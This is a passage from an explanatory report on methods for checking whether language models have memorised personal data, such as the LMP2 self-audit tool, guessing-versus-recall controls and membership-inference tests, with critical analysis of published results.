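score(v) = 0.95 × c(v)/c_max + 0.05 × p(v)

Here c(v) is the number of requests that produced the value v, and c_max is the count for the most frequent value. The term p(v) is the average probability the model gave to v, minus the probability from the same request with "Person" in place of the name. Services such as GPT-5 and Grok-3 return no probabilities, so LMP2 treats each reply as a vote. A vote counts as zero in the smaller term if "Person" produces the same reply. The user sees the top five values as percentages and a confidence score that is high when one value dominates.

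To check the method, Staufer and Morehouse compared public figures with 100 invented people, whose names combined common first names and surnames from different countries. They discarded any name if a web search for it, or for a version with different vowels, suggested another name's spelling. Since no training page describes these people, anything a model produces for them must come from general patterns. Confidence was consistently lower for the invented names than for the public figures, although the gap was smaller for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B than for the other six models.

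This is useful evidence that LMP2 responds to what a model has learned about well-known people, but it is less useful for judging a result about Jane. A Finnish first name with a Portuguese surname suggests conflicting nationalities and languages, so a model may be less confident about it than about an ordinary name, even if neither person appears in its training data. Invented people also have no true eye colour or occupation, so the comparison measures confidence but not accuracy.

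A model can be highly confident in a wrong answer. For public figures' net worth, GPT-4o had an average confidence of 0.85 but a precision of 0.01, so only about 1% of its selected answers matched a true value. A self-audit that displays "85% confidence" beside a wrong figure could easily mislead its user.

The accuracy scores for public figures also need to be read carefully, especially where the answer is a number. Software counted an answer as matching Wikidata if a language model rated the two texts as similar enough in meaning. Two different phone numbers might pass that test, which could explain why Grok-3 has a precision of 0.91 for phone numbers. For dates of birth, precision ranges from 0.73 to 0.93 across the eight models, yet the same table gives the share of true dates found as 0.00 for every model. Those scores are hard to reconcile, so they are weak evidence that the models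 produced exact dates.

### What GPT-4o produced for ordinary people

In the study of 303 EU residents from 19 countries, each participant entered their full name, chose three of 50 features and typed in the true values. LMP2 then queried GPT-4o, and the participant reported whether the top answer was correct. Overall, 45% of the top answers were correct. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

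| Feature | Participants who chose it | Top answer correct | Said the detail was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |
| Father's name | 8 | 0% | 13% |
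| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The 11 features with at least 60% accuracy were the first five in the table plus facial hair, languages spoken, citizenship, place of education, awards received and number of people killed. Only three participants tested awards, and two of them reported a correct answer. Eight tested the number of people they had killed, and GPT-4o was right for seven, presumably by answering zero.

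Staufer and Morehouse argue that naive guessing doesn't explain the results, because GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits. A model that gave everyone the most common answer would do well for people with brown eyes and badly for people with blue eyes. They also found that 60.8% of answers were correct for details that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32.2% for other details. They call the analysis of traits exploratory and accept that cues in names may explain some of the results.

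Other results in the same study suggest that GPT-4o was guessing. Of the participants who tested their occupation, 83% said it was online, but GPT-4o got it right for only 7%. Of those who tested their eye colour, only a third said it was online, but GPT-4o got it right for 72%. The features with high accuracy mostly have few possible answers, whether or not the details are online. Sex or gender alone accounts for about a fifth of the details reported as online, so the gap between 60.8% and 32.2% partly reflects which features people tested.

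The results for different kinds of names also suggest that GPT-4o was guessing. If it were recalling pages about the participants, it should do better with rare names, because fewer other people could be confused with their owners. But accuracy was 45.6% for people who considered their name rare and 50.0% for those who considered it common. This doesn't rule out recall, since people with rare names may also have fewer pages about them online. However, accuracy was much higher for names that suggested a national or cultural background, as we would expect if the model were guessing.

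The results are also uncertain because participants chose their own features and judged the answers themselves, and nobody else could check them. The participants were mostly young and male, and many were from Poland and Portugal. Since 62% were men, answering "male" every time would have been right for roughly that share of people. The published accuracy figures for each feature don't include a similar baseline, so readers can't tell how far GPT-4o exceeded it.

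### The prompts contained part of the answer

A more serious problem is that some of the prompts sent to GPT-4o included the first two characters of the participant's true answer. The paper's method section describes this step, and its software appendix confirms it for the user study. The browser cut each answer to two characters and sent them to the server, which added them to the prompts.

For eye colour, the first two letters can reveal the answer. The tool sent "Jane Doe's eye color is bl" for someone with blue eyes and ended the same sentence with "br" for someone with brown eyes. A model with no information about either person could complete both correctly. The 20 random fragments did not balance this out, because the software built them from a consonant and a vowel or from two vowels, never from two consonants. The fragments "bl", "br" and "gr" could therefore come only from the participant's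 own answer.

Sex or gender has almost the same problem. If a woman typed "female", the prompts always included "fe". The fragment "ma" was one of 235 possible combinations, so it had about a 9% chance of being among the 20 random ones. Most women's tests therefore contained the start of "female" but not the start of "male".

The model got a hint towards "blue" for people with blue eyes and towards "brown" for people with brown eyes. It could therefore score well on both groups without recalling anything about them, and even without any useful cue in their names. This undermines the argument from less common traits.

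The comparison with "Person" should correct for such hints in the probability term, since "Person's eye color is bl" also leads to "blue". But that term makes up only 5% of the ranking score. The other 95% depends on how often the model gave each answer, and every "blue" prompted by "bl" adds to the count.

The hints don't guarantee a correct result, because only five of the 105 requests contain them and a default answer that appears after many random fragments can outnumber the true one. This would explain why GPT-4o got handedness right for only 1 of 17 people, despite receiving the first letters of "right" or "left". Readers can't calculate from the published totals how many correct answers depended on the hints.

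A validation test in the appendix suggests that the prompts containing the start of a true answer determine almost the whole result. Staufer and Morehouse ran LMP2 on Llama 3.1 8B with facts about public figures and varied the number of random fragments. With no random fragments, every prompt contained the start of a true answer, and the true value ranked first in 53.0% of cases. The rate was 53.5% with 20 random fragments and 53.8% with 50. They conclude that 20 fragments are enough. But if the random fragments produced serious competitors, adding 50 of them should have pushed some true answers out of first place and lowered the rate.

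The same test also allows a comparison with WikiMem on the same model, people and 5,478 probe sentences. WikiMem marked 2,599 sentences as memorised and LMP2 marked 2,931, but they agreed on only 1,598. Two unrelated methods with those totals would be expected to agree on about 1,391. The rates for individual properties moved in opposite directions:

| Property | WikiMem | LMP2 with 20 random fragments |
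|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 5.6% | 53.9% |
| Citizenship | 37.2% | 53.1% |
| Languages | 39.4% | 53.9% |
| Occupation | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| Place of birth | 77.0% | 41.9% |

Staufer suggested that safety training caused WikiMem's low score for sex. The same model's higher LMP2 score makes that less likely, although the spelling task might bypass such training. WikiMem's scoring could also be the cause. It corrects for similar names, and because "Jane Eod" suggests a woman just as "Jane Doe" does, the correction would subtract most of that association.

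The 11 features therefore can't count as evidence of recall, though GPT-4o may still have learned something about the participants. The failures are a little more informative, since GPT-4o rarely produced a person's occupation even when some prompts gave the start of the right word. But they don't prove that it lacked the information, because the instruction to correct the last word tends to shorten answers. "New York" may come out as "New", for example, and Staufer and Morehouse note that this puts dates and longer names at a disadvantage.

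The invented names could provide the missing control. A researcher could assign each invented person an eye colour at random, put the colour's first two letters into the prompts and run the same procedure. If "blue" came first about as often for invented people assigned blue as for blue-eyed participants, the letters alone could explain the result. A better test would use the starting letters of every common answer for every person, so that the prompts favoured no answer.

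### Wanting control over harmless answers

Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation and were unsure about another 9%. Even among correct outputs, they considered only 5% a violation. Yet after Staufer and Morehouse explained the European right to erasure, 72% of participants said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them.

These answers are compatible, since someone can want a say over their data without finding a correct guess about their eye colour intrusive. Participants judged violations for three features they had each picked, often harmless ones such as hair colour, while the question about erasure covered anything a model might generate. Outputs about sexual orientation felt like violations to 10% of those who tested it, and one of the nine people who tested a medical condition felt the same, although GPT-4o got none of the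 nine right. Some participants who wanted control said that the data belonged to them, while others worried about misuse or errors.

### Practical problems with auditing yourself

LMP2 identifies a person only by first name and surname. If forty women are called Jane Doe, the model might correctly answer "nurse" for the one being audited only because it read a page about another. A celebrity with a similar-sounding name can also influence the result. Staufer and colleagues consider adding a detail, as in "Jane Doe from Stuttgart", but warn that it may steer the model towards stereotypes about the place.

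Extra details can also change the score for reasons unrelated to identity. In the WikiMem experiments, adding up to four facts about a person lowered both the memorisation rate and the strength in every model. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had found that email addresses became easier to extract when the prompt included a phone number. Staufer attributes the drop in WikiMem to the added facts making more answers plausible, which leaves less probability for the true one. So if "nurse" drops in rank after Jane adds her town, the association may have belonged to a different Jane, or the longer prompt may have weakened it.

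Small changes in wording can also change the result. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave Mikkeli, a town in Finland, as a public figure's birthplace when the sentence used the word "birthplace", but ranked Mikkeli far lower when the sentence used "birth location". Using several phrasings reduces this problem, but all the probe sentences are in English and the Latin alphabet. A model that learned about someone from Greek or Bulgarian pages might respond differently to questions in those languages.

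Facts also change. If Jane left nursing last year, she would mark "nurse" as wrong even though the model might be recalling the old newsletter. Many people also have several languages, employers or past addresses, so more than one answer can be true. In these cases, a list of candidate answers is more useful than a single verdict, as long as the user understands that an outdated answer may be stronger evidence of recall than a current one that is easy to guess.

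Providers also replace their models, so Jane may not be able to repeat a result later. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted recommended recording the date, model version, exact prompts, number of requests and stability of the answers, particularly if someone wants to use the result in an erasure request.

The audit itself reduces Jane's privacy, because she has to give the provider her full name and reveal which details she wants to check. LMP2 keeps her complete answers in the browser but sends the first two characters of each to the provider with her name. Staufer and colleagues stress that they shortened the answers to make the test work with chat services, not to protect privacy. For eye colour or sex, two letters are often as revealing as the whole answer. A pair of consonants also stands out among the random fragments, so the provider could tell at once that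 it came from Jane.

The tool also can't easily prevent someone from testing another person's name. It asks users to agree not to do so, but it doesn't check who they are.

Sending the same set of starting letters for everyone would reduce what the provider learns about each person. If every eye-colour test included "bl", "br", "gr" and "ha", the provider would learn that Jane was curious about her eye colour, but not what it is. She could compare the results with the true answer in her own browser. This works for features with a short list of common answers. It would be much harder for a father's name or a medical condition, where the list would have to be long enough to include the truth without drawing attention to it.

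## Telling recall from guessing

In the LMP2 study, GPT-4o could have got many eye colours right without having learned anything about the participants, because the prompts contained clues. Clues are a problem for any audit that only checks whether an answer is correct. A correct answer is good evidence of recall only if the model would probably have got it wrong without any text about the person. (A correct guess may still matter to her, and European law may still treat it as personal data.)

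Suppose Jane Doe's work address is jane.doe@company.example, and an auditor prompts a model with "Jane Doe works at Company. Her email address is". A model with no information about Jane can still guess the address correctly by joining her names with a dot and adding her employer's domain. Suppose this pattern is right for 40% of people, and the model has memorised 10% of people's addresses and outputs those 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 people, the model recalls 90 of the 100 addresses it has memorised and guesses correctly for 360 of the other 900. Only 90 of its 450 correct answers, or 20%, come from recall.

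Phone numbers are much harder to guess. If the chance of guessing one is one in a million, the model will almost certainly guess none of the 900 it hasn't memorised, so practically every correct answer comes from recall.

Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is very common. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people are right-handed. A model that answers "right-handed" every time scores 90%, although it is wrong about every left-handed person. A fairer score compares the model with a baseline that always gives the commonest answer:

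gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The constant answer has a gain of zero. A model with 92% accuracy has a gain of (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.2, or a fifth of the possible improvement.

Even a real gain may come from clues in people's names. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model predicts a person's nationality by first listing people it associates with the name, then choosing an answer based on their nationalities. A model can similarly guess something about Jane from what it learned about other people it associates with her name.

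### Consistent answers and exact copies

A model's guesses can stay quite stable when the auditor rewords the question. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) asked models about invented people and kept answers that ranked among the top three for at least five wordings of the same question. For Llama 2 13B, they collected 2,062 such combinations of an invented person, a property and a value, none of which the model could have recalled. Some answers followed from the name, as when a Korean-sounding name suggests South Korea. Others followed from the wording, since "was born in" can make "London" likely whoever the sentence is about.

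The team also checked 1,209 facts that researchers often use as examples of what GPT-2 XL knows. They judged that 510 of the model's correct answers probably relied on such clues. To identify real recall, they required a consistent answer with no such clue and used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model had memorised the fact. Page views can't be used for Jane, who has no Wikipedia page.

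An exact copy of a long passage is much harder to produce by guessing, but it doesn't show which page the model learned from. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the 40% had therefore come from near-copies and shorter fragments, though a few completions followed predictable patterns such as counting.

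The training data for Jane's comparison model must exclude reworded copies of her profile as well as exact ones. Otherwise the comparison model could still output her phone number, and the auditor would mistake the audited model's recall for guessing.

### How much of the answer is in the prompt

Luo and colleagues deal with clues by measuring how much of the correct answer the prompt already contains. Their approach, which they call cue-resistant memorisation, counts a correct output as evidence only if this overlap is low:

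overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and target / length of target

The software first converts everything to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, it keeps only the digits. For email addresses, it calculates the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain without its ending, then averages the two, weighted by length.

The table shows the overlap for two possible addresses for Jane. One prompt is the sentence above that mentions her employer, and the other is "The email address of Jane Doe is".

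| Address | Prompt with name and employer | Prompt with name only |
|---|---|---|
| jane.doe@company.example | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| jd4471@company.example | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The longest strings shared by the second address and the first prompt are one of the six letters before the @ sign and all seven letters of "company", so the overlap is (1 + 7) / 13 = 0.62.

The researchers then calculate a hit rate below a threshold τ:

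hit rate(τ) = correct outputs with overlap below τ / all prompts with overlap below τ

They applied this to nearly 49,000 combinations of a name, an email address and a phone number from a public web corpus, covering 32 languages. Each prompt was the 100 tokens before the detail in the original text. The largest model they tested, mGPT3-13B, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap for email addresses was 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18.

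When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate for email addresses fell to nearly zero in every language. Correct phone numbers also came almost entirely from prompts with high overlap. Many of these prompts already contained a fax number or extension that differed from the correct one by only one or two digits.

Prompts that gave little more than a name produced very few addresses, and about 80% of the correct ones were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. The best evidence of guessing comes from 16,826 examples with addresses outside the training data. At each level of overlap, the models succeeded about as often on these as on addresses they had been trained on.

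These results show that many supposed leaks of email addresses are guesses, but they don't show that recall is rare in current models. The models tested are old and fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, produced Enron addresses that followed no obvious pattern. Luo and colleagues also took only the most probable continuation of each prompt, which misses details a model produces only occasionally. Even in their data, mGPT3-13B produced one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number with an overlap of 0.33. These may be recall, although the numbers could belong to businesses and appear on many pages.

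The overlap rule can also discard real memories. With the employer in the prompt, jd4471@company.example has an overlap of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it, even though a model could hardly guess "4471". The measure counts shared characters but does not account for how hard the remaining ones are to predict.

A low overlap between a name and an email address also doesn't prove that the model recalled the address. A name in Cyrillic script shares no characters with an address in Latin script, even if the address is just the name transliterated, which the model could guess.

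### Inserting biographies at random

Overlap shows whether a model could have guessed an answer, but not whether it did. Researchers can measure the effect of training text directly with Hubble, the set of paired models described earlier. Wei and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, giving each person a random nationality and occupation. They then picked a name, birthplace and university that suited the nationality, and added a random date of birth, email address and long identification code. Each biography was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data.

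The researchers could therefore compare a model trained with the insertions to one trained without them, and inserted biographies to those they had left out. Both comparisons are useful because the models trained with insertions assigned higher probabilities even to the left-out biographies than the standard models did. They had learned the format of the biographies and which details tend to go together.

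Suppose an invented biography has a negative log-likelihood of 60 under the standard model. Under the model with insertions, the average is 45 for similar biographies that were left out and 20 for similar ones that appeared 64 times. The total drop is 40, of which 15 comes from learning the format and 25 from training on the biography itself. An auditor who compared only the two models would attribute all 40 to recall of that biography.

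In the second comparison, biographies were inserted or left out at random, so the two groups differ, on average, only in how often they appeared. A clear difference in the model's performance between them must therefore come from the copies. The standard models show how much can be guessed. They often inferred a person's nationality from the name, and general patterns in ordinary web text can also link nationalities to likely birthplaces and universities. Without a comparison model, an audit could have counted these guesses as leaks.

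The success of an attack depended on the prompt and the type of detail. In the multiple-choice tests, the models chose among 10 candidates, or 15 for email addresses. When the prompt contained only the person's name and nationality, the models chose most details almost perfectly for the most heavily repeated biographies, but they chose the right occupation less than half the time. In tests without a list of candidates, short prompts worked less well for details that came later in the biography.

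Email addresses were an exception and could be extracted with every type of prompt. In the multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus picked the right address for 86% of frequently repeated biographies, even though the wrong options closely resembled it.

The identification codes show the risk of relying on one prompt. The models could pick a person's code from a list and could write it out when given the rest of the biography. When given only the name, they continued with a generic statement and never produced the code.

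Hubble also includes an intermediate case, in which a model uses memorised text to infer something the text doesn't state. The researchers inserted chats by people with assigned personalities but left out the personality descriptions. Given a username, the models chose the right description from ten about as often as they would by chance. When they were given a description instead, their best result at choosing the right username was 34%, compared with 10% by chance, on chats that had appeared 64 times.

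Nobody can run this experiment on a deployed model, because random assignment has to happen before training. Hubble gives an idea of how much computing it would take to retrain a model without Jane's newsletter page. Each 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens took about 7,600 hours of processor time on A100 chips. At the same rate, a corpus the size of Llama 3's would take more than 1.1 million hours. Random insertion also measures the average effect across many biographies, so Jane couldn't use it to find out whether a model had memorised hers.

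### Repetition and dilution

Hubble can still show what makes recall more likely. Biographies that appeared more often in the training data were easier to recover, and larger models needed fewer copies to memorise them. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorised less than models trained on 100 billion, because the biographies made up a smaller share of the data. Texts inserted only in the last quarter of training were easier to extract than texts spread throughout it.

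A model can also learn personal details from paraphrased copies of a profile. In the easiest multiple-choice test, where the prompt contained everything except the detail being tested, the 8-billion-parameter model could reach 100% accuracy when trained on exact copies and reached 89% when trained on paraphrases. Removing exact duplicates of Jane's profile would therefore give her limited protection if several websites had rewritten it.

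Real emails show a similar effect of repetition. Shao and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of times a name and address appeared near each other grew by the same factor. For example, if going from 10 appearances to 100 adds two percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 adds about two more. But nobody assigned these addresses at random, so the ones that appear often may also be easier to guess.

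Repetition has a less regular effect when a detail appears only a few times. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) examined details that appeared fewer than 10 times in a model's fine-tuning data. More copies didn't consistently make a detail easier to recover, and the pattern varied by type of detail.

A profile that appears once in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is much more diluted than anything in Hubble. But the most capable commercial models are probably much larger than Hubble's, which makes memorisation more likely. These effects oppose each other, so we can't use Hubble to estimate how likely a commercial model is to have memorised Jane's single newsletter profile.

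### Controls for a real person

Since Jane can't remove herself from a model's training data, she can change the name in the question instead. Wang and Song (2026) tried this in *When the Text Is Silent* with 995 public figures and three commercial models. They compared each figure with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one with a small spelling change, and an unrelated invented name matching the figure's region and gender.

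In one test, the models read a short text that didn't mention the person's job, with instructions to use only that text. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the public figure's remembered occupation in 17% of cases, but never for invented names. Names that shared only the figure's first name or surname had no effect either. Since the answer depended on the full name, recall is a much better explanation than guessing. By contrast, all three models often inferred gender from the name alone, even for invented people.

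Asking a model whether it recognises Jane would be a poor test. In the same study, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to recognise 20% of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna claimed 14.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed 5%. Misspelled names are poor controls, since the models connected between 66% and 95% of them with the real public figure.

To test whether a model associates Jane with nursing, an auditor could choose 99 other women's names, all with the first name Jane and surnames of similar origin and frequency. The auditor puts each name into the same sentence and records the probability of "nurse", or how often the model answers "nurse" if it doesn't report probabilities. The result is:

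p = (1 + controls that score at least as high as Jane) / (1 + number of controls)

If no control scores as high as Jane Doe, p is 0.01. If her name were no different from the others, it would come first only 1% of the time. If seven controls score at least as high, p is 0.08, which is much weaker evidence. Testing many details also produces false alarms. With 50 independent details and no recall, the chance that at least one will have a p of 0.01 is about 40%.

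For a phone number, it is better to vary the answer by comparing Jane's number with 99 others that have the same area code and length. This avoids the area-code problem in the ProPILE test. A model trained before the newsletter went online can serve as a rough comparison, though it will differ from the newer model in many other ways.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
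| Always giving the commonest answer | High accuracy due only to a common answer | Clues in the name or prompt |
| Other people called Jane | Guesses from the first name | Guesses from the surname |
| Other people called Doe | Guesses from the surname | Guesses from the first name |
| Wrong answers in the same format | Guesses from an area code or address pattern | A number that Jane shares with her clinic |
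| A prompt without the employer or similar details | Copying those details from the prompt | Guesses from the name, and recall that needs the missing details |
| A model trained before the page existed | Guesses that the older model could also make | Better guessing by the newer model |

None of these controls distinguishes Jane from another woman with the same name, so the auditor should also test a detail that is unique to the right Jane and hard to guess, such as her direct phone number.

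## Testing whether a person's text was in the training data

The tests so far start from a fact about Jane Doe. An auditor can also start from a text, such as the newsletter's profile of her, and test whether the developer trained a model on it. This is called membership inference. A text in the training data is called a member, and any other text is a non-member.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) used black-box access to test whether records were in the training data of classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where membership is itself sensitive because it shows that someone was a patient. Jane's profile is already public, so its membership matters to her mainly as evidence that the developer used her data.

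### Two kinds of error

Membership inference is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the text was not in the training data. The auditor calculates a score from the model's response to the text, such as its negative log-likelihood, and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

true positive rate = share of members that the test flags

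false positive rate = share of non-members that the test flags

A looser threshold raises both the share of members (texts in the training data) that the test correctly flags and the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Papers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

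Neither rate tells Jane how likely a positive result is to be right, because that also depends on how many candidates were members. If m is the share of members, then:

chance that a positive is right = (true positive rate × m) / (true positive rate × m + false positive rate × (1 − m))

Suppose an auditor runs a test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% on 10,000 web pages. If half of the pages were in the training data, the test flags 500 of those and 50 others, so 91% of the flagged pages were in the training data. If only 1% of the pages were in the training data, it flags 10 of those and 99 others, and the share falls to 9%. Jane doesn't know which case is closer to hers, because she can't tell how likely the developer was to collect a small clinic's newsletter.

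A useful test and a useless one can have the same average accuracy. Suppose one test flags 10% of members and no non-members, while another flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members. On equal numbers of each, both tests are right 55% of the time. But a positive from the first test is conclusive, while a positive from the second is correct only 55% of the time. AUC has a similar weakness because it gives weight to thresholds that no auditor would use to accuse anyone.

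### Scores for a single text

The simplest score is the loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood per token. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text, but the text may also be easy to predict, which is again the problem of telling recall from guessing. Other scores try to correct for this. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard program that shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few very surprising words. A third subtracts the loss under a reference model, ideally a comparison model.

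The table applies these scores to two invented 200-token texts. Jane's profile is in the training data, and a parking notice full of stock phrases is not. The symbol ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of one token. In every row, a lower score is evidence that the text was in the training data.

| Score | Formula | Jane's profile | Parking notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | sum of ℓ / number of tokens | 600 / 200 = 3.0 | 360 / 200 = 1.8 |
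| Compressed size | sum of ℓ / bytes after compression | 600 / 500 = 1.20 | 360 / 320 = 1.13 |
| Min-K%, with K = 20 | average ℓ of the 20% least likely tokens | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Reference model | loss − loss under the reference model | 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4 | 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 |

The first three scores pick the parking notice. Only the reference model shows that the profile is more likely than it should be.

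A single reference model can't show whether a gap of 0.4 is unusual. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, addresses this by training many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that about half of them have seen the profile. The auditor fits one bell curve to the losses from models that saw it and another to the losses from models that didn't:

LiRA score = density of the observed loss under the "seen" curve / density under the "unseen" curve

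Suppose the comparison models' losses on a profile follow two normal curves, with a mean of 3.1 for models trained on the profile and 3.4 for models that weren't, and a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. If the audited model's loss is 3.0, that loss is 6.5 times as likely if the model trained on the profile than if it didn't. If the losses varied twice as much from run to run, the ratio would be only 1.6. LiRA therefore needs a set of comparison models to estimate this variation, and no outsider can train them for a commercial system.

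### Benchmarks that nobody needed the model to solve

To measure how well a score works, researchers need texts they know were or were not in the training data. Most developers don't publish that data, so many studies have used dates, treating pages from before a model's training cutoff as members and later pages as non-members.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that classifiers that never consulted the model beat the best published attacks on all eight benchmarks they tested. One benchmark, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. The best attack caught 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while a program that only looked for dates in the text caught 52.3% and a classifier based on which words appeared caught 94.7%.

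Narrowing the time gap between members and non-members reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One benchmark used research papers posted in February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", a model released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", which refers to a conference with a submission deadline that month. A blind classifier slightly beat the best attack on this benchmark too, though both caught under 3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. An auditor who compared Jane's old profile with this year's newsletters could easily make the same mistake, because the newer issues would mention new staff and new software.

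### Results with fair comparisons

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. The attacks barely beat guessing when the texts inside and outside the training data came from the same sources. One reason the researchers gave is that developers train on huge datasets and pass over them only a few times, so one text has little effect on the model. Another is that a text outside the training data may share long passages with texts inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

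Those attacks were fairly weak, which left open whether a stronger one would succeed. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran the LiRA attack with 128 reference models each time. When models made a single pass over an amount of data in the usual proportion to their size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Ten passes over the data raised it to 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model.

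Many verdicts on individual texts could also change if the researchers repeated the training with the data in a different order. Half of all texts in the pool were in the training data, compared with 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores. If only one text in a hundred had been in the training data, a positive result at the same threshold would have been right about 2% of the time.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

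Hayes and colleagues trained their own small models, whereas *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled test on a developer's actual training recipe. The test used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the training data and its order. The researchers repeated a late stage of the training, covering 50 billion tokens, and replaced 0.135% of those tokens with new documents. To choose the new documents, they matched candidates in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random. The institute's original model served as the comparison, because its training used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

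The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Training on a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But the gains varied so much between documents that they rarely identified any particular one:

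| What the auditor can compare the model with | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | The same, with a standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (loss only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |
| The version published before this training stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| The original run, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% |

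The standardised score divides a document's average gain by its standard error, so a small gain spread evenly over many tokens counts for more than the same gain from a few. Compressed size and Min-K% did no better than the loss, with AUCs of 0.517 and 0.527. Even with an almost ideal comparison model, which no outsider would have, the test missed more than 90% of the documents that were in the training data.

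Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, a repository of research papers, and the model also assigned higher likelihoods to arXiv papers that the researchers had not inserted. The average log-likelihood of those papers rose by 0.042 per token, while inserted arXiv papers gained only 0.023 more than their partners. A model trained on many other clinics' newsletters might similarly assign a higher likelihood to Jane's profile, even if the profile was not in its training data.

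Setting a separate threshold for each source, using known non-members from that source, partly solves the problem. This raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 16.5%, or to 31.4% with the standardised score. For short posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the detection rate was 52% even with the plain score. Jane's profile is short, which may help, but the auditor would need many similar profiles that the developer definitely didn't use.

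Repetition in the training data makes text much easier to detect. The test detected 6% of arXiv papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. Further training as a chat assistant preserved 89% of the average effect, so an auditor can't assume that such training removes the evidence.

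The experiment covers one fairly small model and one training stage. A larger model might memorise more from a single appearance of a text. The experiment also used a model trained on exactly the institute's data in a different order. For most commercial models, an outsider would have to guess at the training data to do this.

### Which numbers to report

In November 2026, Baidoo and Diboo argued in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that accuracy and AUC give a misleading picture of privacy risk, and that researchers should report several measures together, including the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less. The OLMo results support their argument, because a test with a seemingly respectable AUC of 0.767 caught only 3.8% of members. Banaei and colleagues add that claims about single documents should state how often a positive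 result would be correct, given the share of candidate documents that are members. In their study, a positive result would be correct 79% of the time if half the candidates were members, but 0.8% of the time if one in 500 was.

Baidoo and Diboo's alternative is less convincing. They combine five signals into one leakage score and average it across both members and non-members, so the score can't be used to tell whether the two groups differ. They also give no experimental results for it.

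### When the model returns only text

Most of these scores need the probability of a text that the auditor supplies, which chat services generally don't provide. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed an attack that uses only generated text. The auditor gives the model the first half of a document and asks it to continue, 50 or 100 times. For each continuation, software calculates how much of the true second half it reproduces:

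coverage = words of the true ending that lie in a shared run of at least L words / all words of the true ending

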